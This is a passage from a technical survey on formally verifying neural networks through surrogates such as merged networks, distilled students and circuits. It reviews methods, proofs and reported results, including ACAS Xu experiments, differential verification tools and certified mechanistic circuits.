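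The surrogates that settled these queries averaged 385 neurons on the first set and 104 on the second, compared with 310 in the original networks, including inputs and outputs. Those on the first set were larger than the originals because the initial splitting can quadruple the number of hidden neurons, and refinement had undone much of the merging. Surrogates this large make proofs faster but are no simpler to read than the original networks.

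The later *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds an operation that removes a neuron instead of merging it, and chooses refinements by how much accuracy they restore on the spurious counterexample.

### Networks with interval weights

A surrogate can also bound the output from both sides if its weights are ranges instead of single numbers. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) calls this an interval neural network. Each time it runs, it may use any weight within each range, so one input can produce many outputs, which are meant to include the original network's output.

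If each merged connection gets the range from the smallest to the largest of the weights it replaces, the reduced network's possible outputs can exclude the original network's output. Suppose an input of 1 feeds two hidden neurons with weight 1, and the output adds them with weight 1, giving 2. Merging the hidden neurons with this rule produces a network whose weights are all 1 and whose only output is 1, because the merged neuron replaces two neurons but is added only once.

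Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal therefore multiply the range by the number of neurons merged at the connection's lower end. If that number is n, and the merged neurons have activations vᵢ and outgoing weights wᵢ, then

Σ wᵢvᵢ = w × (average of the vᵢ)

for some w between n times the smallest weight and n times the largest. This holds because the activations are not negative. In one of their examples, two pairs of neurons have connections with weights 7, 8, 10 and 11, and the merged connection has the range 14 to 22.

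The proof has the same structure as a simulation between transition systems. It maps each state of the original network to the average activation in each group. Whenever the original moves from one layer to the next, some choice of weights in the interval network takes the old averages to the new ones. Inputs and outputs stay unmerged, so every output of the original is also a possible output of the interval network.

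In the example with φ(0.8x) and φ(x), the merged neuron has an incoming weight between 0.8 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, so the output lies between 1.6x and 2x. f is within 0.2 of either end of that range, whereas Prabhakar's formula gave 2.8 for the same merge.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tried the method on ACAS Xu networks and reported one in detail. They merged its neurons at random into 2 to 32 groups, with 30 groupings for each number of groups, and used an optimisation program to find the largest possible output. The program never finished on the unreduced network. It finished on the reduced ones, but the time rose steeply with the number of groups, while the computed upper limit on the output fell. With only two groups, that limit varied by a factor of two depending on which neurons were merged, so a random grouping can lose a lot of precision even though every grouping is sound.

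### Merging for one region of inputs

The methods so far use only the weights to decide how to combine neurons. If the conclusion concerns a small region of inputs, a program can also use the activations in that region. For each neuron, the method in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* computes an interval that contains its activation for every input in the region. It can then merge neurons whose intervals all lie close to the same value into a constant. It multiplies their intervals by their outgoing weights and adds the results to the biases of the next layer, which become ranges instead of single numbers.

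The method works for any activation function that acts on one neuron at a time, and it suits sigmoids, which level off near 0 and 1. For a given image of a handwritten digit, many sigmoid neurons are close to one of these limits and stay there when the image changes slightly. By contrast, the same paper reports that methods that cluster neurons by their behaviour on a dataset still keep 80–90% of the neurons when they must provide formal error bounds.

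The drawback is that each region needs its own surrogate. In the example f(x) = φ(0.8x) + φ(x), merging both neurons for inputs from 0.9 to 1 gives the range 1.62 to 1.8. This is exactly the range of f on that region, but the surrogate no longer depends on x. It can be used to prove statements about the whole region, such as "the output is above 1.6", but not about how the output changes within it.

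*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this kind of merging to produce a proof about the original network, or a counterexample if the property fails.

### Choosing the small network's weights

Merging keeps the original's weights or sums of them, which may not be the best weights for a small network. Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2024), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, fix the size of the small network g first and then compute its weights together with a guarantee of the form

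‖f(x) − g(x)‖² ≤ c₁‖x‖² + c₂

for every x in a box of inputs. They choose the weights to make a weighted sum of c₁ and c₂ small. The square root of the right-hand side can serve as ε in the margin rule.

To make this tractable, Drummond and colleagues replace each activation function with simple conditions that it satisfies. For φ, these are φ(s) ≥ 0, φ(s) ≥ s, and φ(s)(φ(s) − s) = 0. If some weighted combination of these conditions implies the error bound, the bound holds for the real networks. Searching for the combination is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably at small sizes. Searching for g's weights at the same time introduces products of unknowns, which such programs cannot handle. To remove these products, they restrict the search, so they may miss better small networks, and the bounds are looser than necessary.

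They tested the method on two toy networks. The first had one input and ten hidden neurons, and they built replacements with one to nine hidden neurons. The bound held every time and fell as the replacement grew. The actual worst-case error did not always fall with the bound, and it increased at two hidden neurons.

The second network had four layers of four neurons. A replacement with three layers of three neurons reproduced some of the variation in the original network's output, while a pruned version with 32 of the 56 weights removed produced a constant output. The comparison put pruning at a disadvantage because the researchers did not retrain the pruned network. They used such small networks partly because semidefinite programs scale poorly, and they list larger networks and tighter bounds as open problems.

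### An explanation proved through a smaller network

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use merging to prove that an explanation of a single decision is sufficient. A set of input features is a sufficient explanation if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same predicted class, however the other features change within a radius r. For the bank's network, the applicant's debt and time in the job would be sufficient if, with those two fixed, no change of up to r in the other features could turn the refusal into an approval.

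Merging neurons for the region produces a reduced network that gives, for each class, a range containing the original network's score. A set of features is sufficient for the reduced network if, throughout the region, the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score. Since the original network's scores lie within these ranges, it predicts the same class, ties aside, and the explanation holds for it too.

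The paper illustrates this with a network that has three inputs and two classes, using a simplified form of merging. For the input (0, 1, 1), the scores are 15 and 46, so the network assigns it to the second class. Inputs that are not fixed can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Fixed inputs | Network | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third | Original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Yes |
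| Second and third | Three hidden neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
| Third only | Three hidden neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Not proved |
| Third only | Two hidden neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

The third row is inconclusive because the ranges overlap, but the third input alone is sufficient for the original network. This follows from the result in the last row, which uses a less heavily merged network.

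Bassan and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For each attempt, it merges the network down to as little as 10% of its neurons and checks whether the remaining fixed features are still sufficient. If the check fails, the algorithm runs the original network on the counterexample. If the class changes there too, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the algorithm restores another 10% of the neurons and tries again. Given enough time, it finds the same explanation as a search on the original network, and no feature can be removed from that explanation.

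They compared the two searches on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The networks for these datasets were much larger than ACAS Xu. One layer of the CIFAR-10 network outputs 32,768 values. The table gives the average time per image and the average number of pixels still in the explanation when a time limit expired.

| Dataset | Time on original network | Time with merging | Time limit | Pixels, original network | Pixels with merging |
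|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 of 784 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 |

Merging cut the time by 36% to 56%. The benefit depends on the activation function. On an MNIST network that used φ instead of the sigmoid, with a 20-second limit, explanations shrank only from 440 pixels to 380.

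The researchers also checked explanations from Anchors and from SIS, another method that looks for sufficient features by sampling. At most 25% of these explanations were sufficient on any dataset, and on CIFAR-10 only 3% were for Anchors and 0% for SIS. Both methods are designed to find nearly sufficient features, so this test is stricter than their own goal. Anchors is also far faster, taking about a second or less per image.

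The proved explanations apply to very small changes to the input. The radius was 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, where the network was less robust. In a separate MNIST test, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012, so most of the pixels in the larger explanation were unnecessary at the smaller radius.

The order in which the algorithm tries to free the pixels also affects the size of the explanation. Explanations averaged 153 pixels when it started with the pixels that affect the output least, and 231 when it followed the image's stored order. Both kinds of explanation are sufficient, and both orders aim for one from which no pixel can be removed. The proof therefore shows that the pixels in an explanation are enough to fix the prediction within the given radius, but not that they are the pixels the network relies on.

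## Verifying the worst-case gap between a network and its surrogate

Merging neurons produces a surrogate with a guarantee, but most surrogates come without one. A distilled student, for instance, may have fewer layers than its teacher and share none of its weights. Applying the margin rule to such a pair requires bounding the worst-case gap between the two trained networks. The difference between two networks is itself a network, so verification tools can bound it when the networks are small.

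### The combined network

Xiang and Shao combine the original network f and the surrogate g into a single network that outputs f(x) − g(x). Its first layer contains the first-layer neurons of both networks, all receiving the same input x. In later layers, every connection between a neuron of f and a neuron of g has weight zero, so the two networks compute independently. If g has fewer layers than f, extra layers pass its activations through unchanged. A final layer subtracts the outputs of g from those of f.

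For example, take f(x) = φ(0.8x) + φ(x) and g(x) = 2φ(x), the pair used earlier to illustrate merging, with x between 0 and 1. The combined network has three hidden neurons, φ(0.8x), φ(x) and φ(x), with outgoing weights 1, 1 and −2, so it outputs −0.2x. Its reachable set, the set of all outputs it can produce on this domain, therefore runs from −0.2 to 0. The worst-case gap is the largest absolute value in this set, 0.2.

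Xiang and Shao call this quantity the approximate bisimulation error and compute it as

d(f, g) = sup ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ over all x in the domain,

where sup is the smallest number that no gap exceeds. They also define it as the largest precision at which the two networks are approximately bisimilar, but that would be infinite, because networks that are bisimilar with precision 0.2 are also bisimilar with precision 0.3. The formula gives the intended quantity.

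The formula compares only outputs, so an error of 0 does not show that the two networks share a mechanism. The method works regardless of how g was made, so g could also be a circuit extracted from f.

### Results and running time

Xiang and Shao first tried the method on a randomly generated network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons. They trained a surrogate with two hidden layers of ten neurons on the original network's outputs, then used the reachability tool NNV to compute a bound of ε = 26.12. Whether this bound is useful depends on the scale of the outputs.

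They also report running times for the 27 ACAS Xu networks, of which the surrogates proved 18 safe and left nine uncertain. The table gives one network of each kind:

| Network | ε | Time to verify original | Time to verify surrogate | Original | Result from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁₄ | 0.0041 | 29.3 s | 0.35 s | Safe | Safe |
| N₁₁ | 0.0927 | 463.2 s | 0.19 s | Safe | Uncertain |

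The surrogates are much faster to verify, but the times Xiang and Shao report cover only verification on the compressed network. They give no time for computing ε, which requires analysing the combined network, including the whole original.

The saving would be modest even if computing ε took no time. Verifying all 27 originals took 2,238 seconds. Verifying the surrogates took 13 seconds, but nine cases were uncertain, and verifying their originals took another 1,792 seconds. The method therefore saves about 433 seconds, or 19%, before counting the time to compute ε. It saves time overall only if computing ε takes less than 16 seconds per network on average, compared with an average of 83 seconds to verify an original.

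Bounding the gap can be wasted effort when there is only one property to verify. The analysis bounds the original's outputs before subtracting one network's outputs from the other's, and if those bounds are exact, they are enough to decide whether the property holds. The surrogate saves work when many properties share one domain, because the same ε works for all of them. It can also help with a single property if the difference between the networks is easier to bound than the original's outputs. Someone who wants a surrogate mainly to read it or run it on a small device may still be willing to compute ε.

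*MUC-G4* (2025) works in the opposite direction, reusing results from verifying the original network to save work when verifying the compressed one. It records which combinations of constraints are contradictory in the original and uses them to rule out similar cases in the compressed version. This helps a developer who will deploy the compressed network, but it does not transfer conclusions from the compressed network to the original.

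### Why the exact gap is hard to compute

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a domain produces a gap of at least ε between two networks that use φ. A proposed input is easy to check by running both networks on it, but no polynomial-time method can always find such an input or rule one out unless P = NP. Deciding whether the gap is below ε everywhere in the domain is therefore coNP-complete.

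The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network can produce an output that meets given linear conditions, which is known to be NP-complete. It pairs the network with a modified copy that encodes the conditions. The gap between the two reaches ε for some input exactly when the network can meet the conditions, so a fast method for checking whether the gap reaches ε would also solve the original problem. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, show that the original problem remains NP-hard for networks with one layer.

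Computing the worst-case gap is difficult even when the surrogate g is very simple. If g outputs 0 for every input, the gap is the largest absolute output of the network f, so computing it requires solving a verification problem about f alone.

These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular pair of networks may be easy to verify. They explain why practical tools usually compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, which makes ε larger than the true gap. An inconclusive result can therefore mean either that the networks differ too much or that the analysis was too loose.

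### Tracking the difference through the layers

Much of the looseness comes from analysing each network separately and then subtracting the results. Suppose a tool stores only the range of each neuron. In the example above, f ranges from 0 to 1.8 and g from 0 to 2, so subtracting the ranges gives −2 to 1.8. The resulting bound of 2 is ten times the true gap, because the ranges do not record that f and g receive the same x.

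Better tools store each activation as a linear expression in the inputs, which removes the error in this example. But when a neuron's input can be either negative or positive, φ is not linear, and the tool has to add an error term. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate the consequence by comparing the network

φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(x₁ − x₂)

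with an identical copy, for inputs between 0 and 1. Here z = x₁ − x₂ can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the tightest pair of parallel lines around φ(z) is 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. Each copy's activation could lie anywhere in this band. A tool that treats the two errors as independent can therefore only bound the gap at 0.5, although the true gap is 0. Athavale and colleagues get a bound of 1 because the band in their example is twice as wide as necessary.

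Differential verification instead bounds the difference between the two networks at every layer. Let h and h′ be the activations of the original and the surrogate at one layer, and let W, b and W′, b′ be their weights and constants for the next. Before φ is applied, the difference at the next layer is

(Wh + b) − (W′h′ + b′) = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′ + (b − b′).

The first term carries forward the earlier difference, and the other two add the effect of the changed weights and constants. If the networks have nearly the same weights, the last two terms are small. Applying φ to two numbers can shrink their difference but never enlarge or reverse it, so the new difference lies between 0 and the old one.

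For the two identical copies, every term is 0, so the bound is 0. For f and g, we can write g as φ(x) + φ(x) and pair its neurons with those of f. The differences are −0.2x for the first pair and 0 for the second, so simple ranges now put the output difference between −0.2 and 0, which gives the exact worst-case gap of 0.2.

Paulsen and colleagues introduced this approach in *ReluDiff* (2020) and compared it with two general verifiers that analysed the combined network. *NeuroDiff* (2020) introduced tighter linear bounds on how φ changes a difference.

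*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces a newer tool, VeryDiff. It represents each network's activations, and the differences between them, as linear expressions with shared unknowns, so common terms can cancel. If it cannot prove a bound, it splits the input region in half and tries again on each half.

VeryDiff was tested on ACAS Xu networks with 5% to 30% of their neurons removed, and on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 5% of its neurons removed. The required bound on the gap was 0.05 for ACAS Xu and 1.0 for the digit classifier. The table gives the number of proofs each method found within two minutes per query.

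| Method | ACAS Xu, 306 queries | Digits, 701 queries |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff, tracking the difference | 150 | 352 |
| VeryDiff, subtracting at the end | 149 | 23 |
| α,β-CROWN, a general verifier | 121 | 175 |
| Marabou, a general verifier | 110 | 10 |

Tracking the difference produced 15 times as many proofs for the digits but about the same number for ACAS Xu. This is probably because ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, compared with the digit classifier's 784, so splitting the region quickly makes each part small enough to analyse accurately. VeryDiff also found counterexamples for 153 of the ACAS Xu queries, which left only three undecided. On the digits, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62.

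The largest networks in these experiments had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The proofs covered small regions around 100 reference images, where either every pixel could change slightly or a few chosen pixels could take any value. The proofs therefore do not bound the gap over all possible images.

Differential verification works best when the surrogate keeps most of the original's weights. VeryDiff requires both networks to have the same number of layers, although padding a narrower layer with zeros can make the widths match. In Teuber and colleagues' tests on small networks that classify grains of rice, tracking the difference between the networks gave a median speed-up of more than 100-fold when the absolute differences in weights added up to less than 20. The speed-up shrank as the weights diverged, and the benefit was also smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

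A student trained from random weights need not have neurons that correspond to the teacher's, so there may be little to cancel between the two networks. Xiang and Shao's surrogates also have fewer layers than their originals, which VeryDiff does not support. For such pairs, analyzing the combined network remains the more general method. A surrogate made by pruning or rounding the original's weights is easier to certify, even if it is harder to interpret.

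Researchers have since extended the technique to the related question of how far one network's output can move when its input changes slightly. Athavale and colleagues adapted VeryDiff for this and handled networks with 500 neurons, or with six layers of 50, where earlier tools for the same property managed about 15 neurons. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem by whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative. In each case the possible values after φ form a single triangle, so linear bounds can describe them without including impossible values. On 817 problems, this settled more cases than splitting on the neurons of each run separately. Neither study compares a network with a surrogate, but the same split could also tighten bounds on the gap between the two.

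### Agreement on the class

Two classifiers whose scores differ only slightly can still choose different classes when the top two scores are almost equal. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks choose the same class over a whole region is also coNP-complete. Tracking the difference did not help with this property. On one set of digit queries, VeryDiff produced 1,401 proofs when it tracked the difference and 1,433 when it subtracted at the end. If the original network's top class can lead by an arbitrarily small amount, even a tight bound on the difference cannot rule out a change of class, and computing that bound takes time.

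They therefore require agreement only where the original is confident. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If the top class has a probability of at least c, its score leads every other score by at least

ln(c / (1 − c)).

When the original network is 90% confident, its top class scores at least 2.2 higher than any other. The surrogate chooses the same class if this lead is more than 2ε, where ε bounds the difference between the two models' scores for each class. A bound of ε = 1.0 therefore guarantees agreement wherever the original's confidence is above 88%.

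Teuber and colleagues applied the confidence requirement to small networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider. They pruned 10% to 50% of the neurons and briefly retrained the networks. Of 1,600 queries, 1,427 had counterexamples, which are inputs where the original was confident and the pruned network chose another class. VeryDiff proved agreement for 77 queries and α,β-CROWN for 18. Many failures were to be expected, since some of the pruned networks had lost about half their accuracy. But the test covered wide ranges of inputs, and for the networks that kept their accuracy, it makes pruning look much worse than overall accuracy would.

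### Training a surrogate to reduce the gap

If the true gap is too large, the surrogate has to change, because a tighter analysis cannot reduce the gap. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, compute ε for a distilled student, look for inputs where the student's output is far from its teacher's, and retrain the student with corrected outputs for those inputs. They repeat this process until ε falls below a chosen threshold.

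One experiment used a randomly generated teacher with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and a student, the surrogate, with two hidden layers of five. For two inputs between 0 and 0.5, retraining reduced ε, the bound on the worst-case gap between their outputs, by 36%, from 0.107 to 0.069. If the surrogate's output were 0.08 above a threshold, the smaller bound would guarantee that the teacher's output was also above it, but the larger bound would not. The result comes from a single pair of very small networks.

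Chen and colleagues also argue that ordinary distillation reduces the worst-case gap, because at a high temperature (a setting that evens out the teacher's probabilities) it approximately minimises the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. But training minimises the average squared difference over a sample, which can fall while the gap at a rare input grows, so the guarantee comes from recomputing ε after training.

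The correction formula, as printed, also adds a positive multiple of the gap to the student's output even when the teacher's output is lower, which would move the student's target away from the teacher's output. Using the teacher's outputs as targets would avoid this problem.

### A guarantee for most of a region

A few extreme inputs can make the worst-case gap large even if the surrogate is close to the original almost everywhere else. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) therefore certifies that the gap is at most ε on at least a proportion γ of a region's volume. This means that an input chosen uniformly at random from the region has a gap of at most ε with probability at least γ.

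SimCert tracks the difference through the layers to obtain two linear functions of the input, one that is never above the true difference f(x) − g(x) and one that is never below it. The gap can exceed ε only where the upper function is above ε or the lower function is below −ε. So the certified proportion is

γ = 1 − P(upper function > ε) − P(lower function < −ε).

SimCert does not compute the two probabilities exactly but bounds them with Bernstein's inequality. For a quantity Z with variance σ² that never differs from its mean by more than M, the inequality gives

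P(Z ≥ mean + t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

PROVEN, the earlier method that Li and colleagues adapt for comparison, uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a Z whose range has width K, Hoeffding's bound is exp(−2t²/K²), which does not depend on the variance. Bernstein's inequality can be tighter when Z usually stays close to its mean.

In the paper's example, x is uniform between −1 and 1, ε is 0.5, and the difference satisfies

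0.09x − 0.45 ≤ f(x) − g(x) ≤ 0.03x + 0.40.

The upper line has a mean of 0.40, so it has to rise by t = 0.10 to reach 0.5. The lower line has a mean of −0.45 and has to fall by only 0.05 to reach −0.5. The two inequalities, and a direct calculation from the same lines, give these results:

| Method | Chance that upper line exceeds 0.5 | Chance that lower line is below −0.5 | Certified proportion |
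|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | at most 0.004 | at most 0.857 | 0.139 |
| Bernstein | at most 0.021 | at most 0.743 | 0.236 |
| Direct calculation | 0 | 2/9 | 7/9, or 0.778 |

A short direct calculation shows that the upper line never rises above 0.43 and that the lower line is below −0.5 only when x is below −5/9, which covers 2/9 of the region. Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's here, but both discard most of the information in the two lines.

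Unlike the proportion alone, the lines also show where any exceptions must lie. The gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.5 for every x ≥ −5/9, so the margin rule applies to each of those inputs.

With many input variables, the lines become weighted sums and the exact proportion is harder to calculate, so a quick inequality is more useful. An auditor can instead use random sampling. If both networks are run on 30,000 uniformly random inputs and no gap exceeds ε, then with 95% confidence the gap is within ε on at least 99.99% of inputs. SimCert's result has no sampling error, but sampling requires no access to the weights and avoids loose bounds.

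Li and colleagues tested SimCert on ACAS Xu networks, digit classifiers and a classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). On the ACAS Xu networks, it generally gave narrower ranges for the proportion than Hoeffding's inequality, especially for small ε. For the digits, they measured the largest change to 15 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, for which they could certify 99.99% of the region. Bernstein's inequality raised this maximum from 0.021 to 0.032 for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, and from 0.012 to 0.017 for one with four.

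The photograph classifier had five layers of 2,048 neurons. Li and colleagues pruned it by 1% to 15%, allowed 30 random pixels to change, and compared the certified radii with those from a worst-case analysis by NeuroDiff:

| Share pruned | ε | Radius for every input | Radius for 99.99%, Hoeffding | Radius for 99.99%, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
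| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Allowing exceptions on 0.01% of the region increased the radius by 9% to 20% over the worst-case analysis, a modest gain for giving up a guarantee that covers every input. The radius is larger at 15% pruning than at 10%, but Li and colleagues also allowed a larger gap at 15%, so the increase does not mean that heavier pruning made the networks more alike.

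The proportion also depends on treating every combination of pixel values in the region as equally likely. As with the randomly generated census records, real inputs may be distributed very differently, so 0.01% of the region's volume could contain many of them.

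## Proofs for circuits and mechanistic explanations

A circuit is a surrogate that keeps some of the original network's components and holds the others at constant values, so a verifier can compare it with the network as it would any other surrogate. Researchers usually choose which components to keep by testing on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead run a verifier at every step of the search to find circuits that provably match the network throughout a region of inputs.

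### Circuits with a guarantee

To run a circuit C, one has to choose values α for the components it leaves out, usually zero or their average over a dataset. Write f(x) for the network's output and f_C(x | α) for the circuit's. A circuit is input-robust over a region Z if, for a fixed α,

‖f_C(z | α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Here Z is a set of small balls around chosen inputs, and δ is the tolerance.

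This guarantee depends on the choice of α, and a component may never be zero when the network is in use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second property. A circuit is patching-robust at a reference input x if

‖f_C(x | α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every reachable α,

where α is reachable if some input in Z makes the left-out components take those values together.

The verifier checks input-robustness on a combined network like Xiang and Shao's, in which both models receive the same input. The patching check needs two inputs because the circuit runs on x while its left-out components take their values from the full network's run on z. The verifier then bounds how far the circuit's output can be from f(x) for any z in Z. A single larger query can check both properties.

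A patching guarantee over a small region can give little information about which components matter. The earlier example, f(x) = φ(0.8x) + φ(x), shows this when inputs range from 0.9 to 1 and the circuit keeps only the second neuron. The first neuron's value lies between 0.72 and 0.8. At x = 0.95 the network outputs 1.71 and the circuit outputs between 1.67 and 1.75, so the circuit is patching-robust with δ = 0.04. Yet the omitted neuron supplies 44% of the output. With δ = 0.1, a circuit that omits both neurons also passes, because a constant can approximate either neuron over such a small region.

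The search for a circuit is greedy. It starts with the whole network, goes through the components one at a time, and removes each one if the remaining circuit still passes the check. Hadad and colleagues ran two versions, one that checked the tolerance on sampled inputs and one that used the verifier α,β-CROWN. With each version, they built 100 circuits on each of four image datasets, including TaxiNet, a set of images for guiding aircraft on the ground. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. Each filter detects one local pattern across an image. Both versions set the removed components to zero.

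| Dataset | Size, sampled | Input-robust, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust by construction, because the search rejects any removal that the verifier cannot certify. Most circuits found by sampling failed close to the inputs used to find them, and the certified circuits had only 2% to 26% more components. Certification took much longer than sampling, which averaged under a second.

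The patching results are similar. Circuits found with the left-out components set to zero were robust to the other values those components could reach in 38% to 58% of cases, and circuits found with them set to their averages were robust in 33% to 63%. The certified circuits were about the same size as these, and on MNIST they were smaller, with 17 neurons compared with 20 for zeros and 19 for averages. This can happen because a greedy search does not always find the smallest circuit, and changing the check can change which components it keeps.

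### Four meanings of "minimal"

People prefer small circuits because they are easier to read, and papers often describe a circuit as minimal. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four things this can mean, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The network has six components,

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

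and combines them all with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂. In this example, a circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is some component whose removal breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
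| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, even though v₆ does nothing. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ computes x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁, where v₂ and v₃ each contribute one x₁. Removing either of them breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which is enough alone. A search that tests only single removals would stop at the three-component circuit and miss the smaller one.

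The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both subset-minimal and share no components. Someone who found the first would conclude that the network passes x₂ straight through, while someone who found the second would conclude that it recovers x₂ from two other signals. Choosing the circuit with fewer components would select the first, but nothing in the network makes the smaller circuit the real mechanism.

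On this network, the greedy search returns a circuit of five components, although one is enough. Starting from v₁, it keeps each of the first five because removing any one of them while the others are present would make the circuit unfaithful, and it removes only v₆. This happens because adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. For example, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not.

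A check is monotonic if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful. The greedy search then always returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that it returned a circuit C that would remain faithful without some group of components S. When the search tested a component i from S, the current circuit contained all of C. Without i, it still contained everything in C except S. Since C without S is faithful, monotonicity implies that the current circuit without i was faithful too, so the search would have removed i.

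Checking both kinds of robustness together can make the check monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes still passes when components are added. An added component computes its own value instead of taking a patched one, so the circuit still passes if the patching check already covered every value the component could compute. Hadad and colleagues prove this for circuits that are input-robust over Z and patching-robust over a region containing Z, provided that any mixture of reachable values is itself reachable. That condition is hard to meet because activations tend to be correlated. In the example with φ(0.8x) and φ(x), the first neuron can be 0.72 and the second can be 1, but no single input produces both.

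Stronger forms of minimality need more calls to the verifier. For a network with 1,000 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about ten checks. A greedy search takes 1,000, and repeating that search until no single component can be removed can take on the order of a million.

Finding the smallest faithful circuit directly would mean trying every subset of components. Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If the check is monotonic, the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. Their program finds blocking sets by removing up to three components at a time from the full network, then computes the smallest set that includes a member of each one found. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of every faithful circuit.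 In some runs the greedy circuit was that size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses "certified" in a different sense. It guarantees that a search would make the same decisions about which components to include if a limited number of examples in its dataset changed. The method runs the search on many random subsets of the data. In 40 repetitions for each of 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap between pairs of circuits averaged 97.3%. This stability is useful because circuits found by ordinary methods can vary a lot between runs. But the guarantee does not bound the gap between circuit and network, so a stable search could still return the same poor circuit every time.

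### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound applies directly to the original network, so it doesn't have to be transferred from a surrogate.

Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number b, and a mathematical argument that b is at most the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the bound low but not false. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Running the network on every possible input also counts as a proof, and its bound is exact, but it is extremely long and requires no understanding of the network. They hypothesize that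 a good explanation allows a shorter proof without lowering the bound much.

They tested this on the Max-of-K task, in which a network reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 16.8 million possible lists when K = 4, few enough to try them all, but about 10³⁶ when K = 20. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, which were right on 99.92% of lists on average.

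The networks all work in much the same way. The last position attends mostly to the largest number in the list, and the attention head copies that number to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Other parts of the network, such as those that depend on the order of the list, have almost no effect.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different degrees. When a strategy does not compute a value exactly, the program uses the value that would lower accuracy most.

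| What the program goes through | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% |

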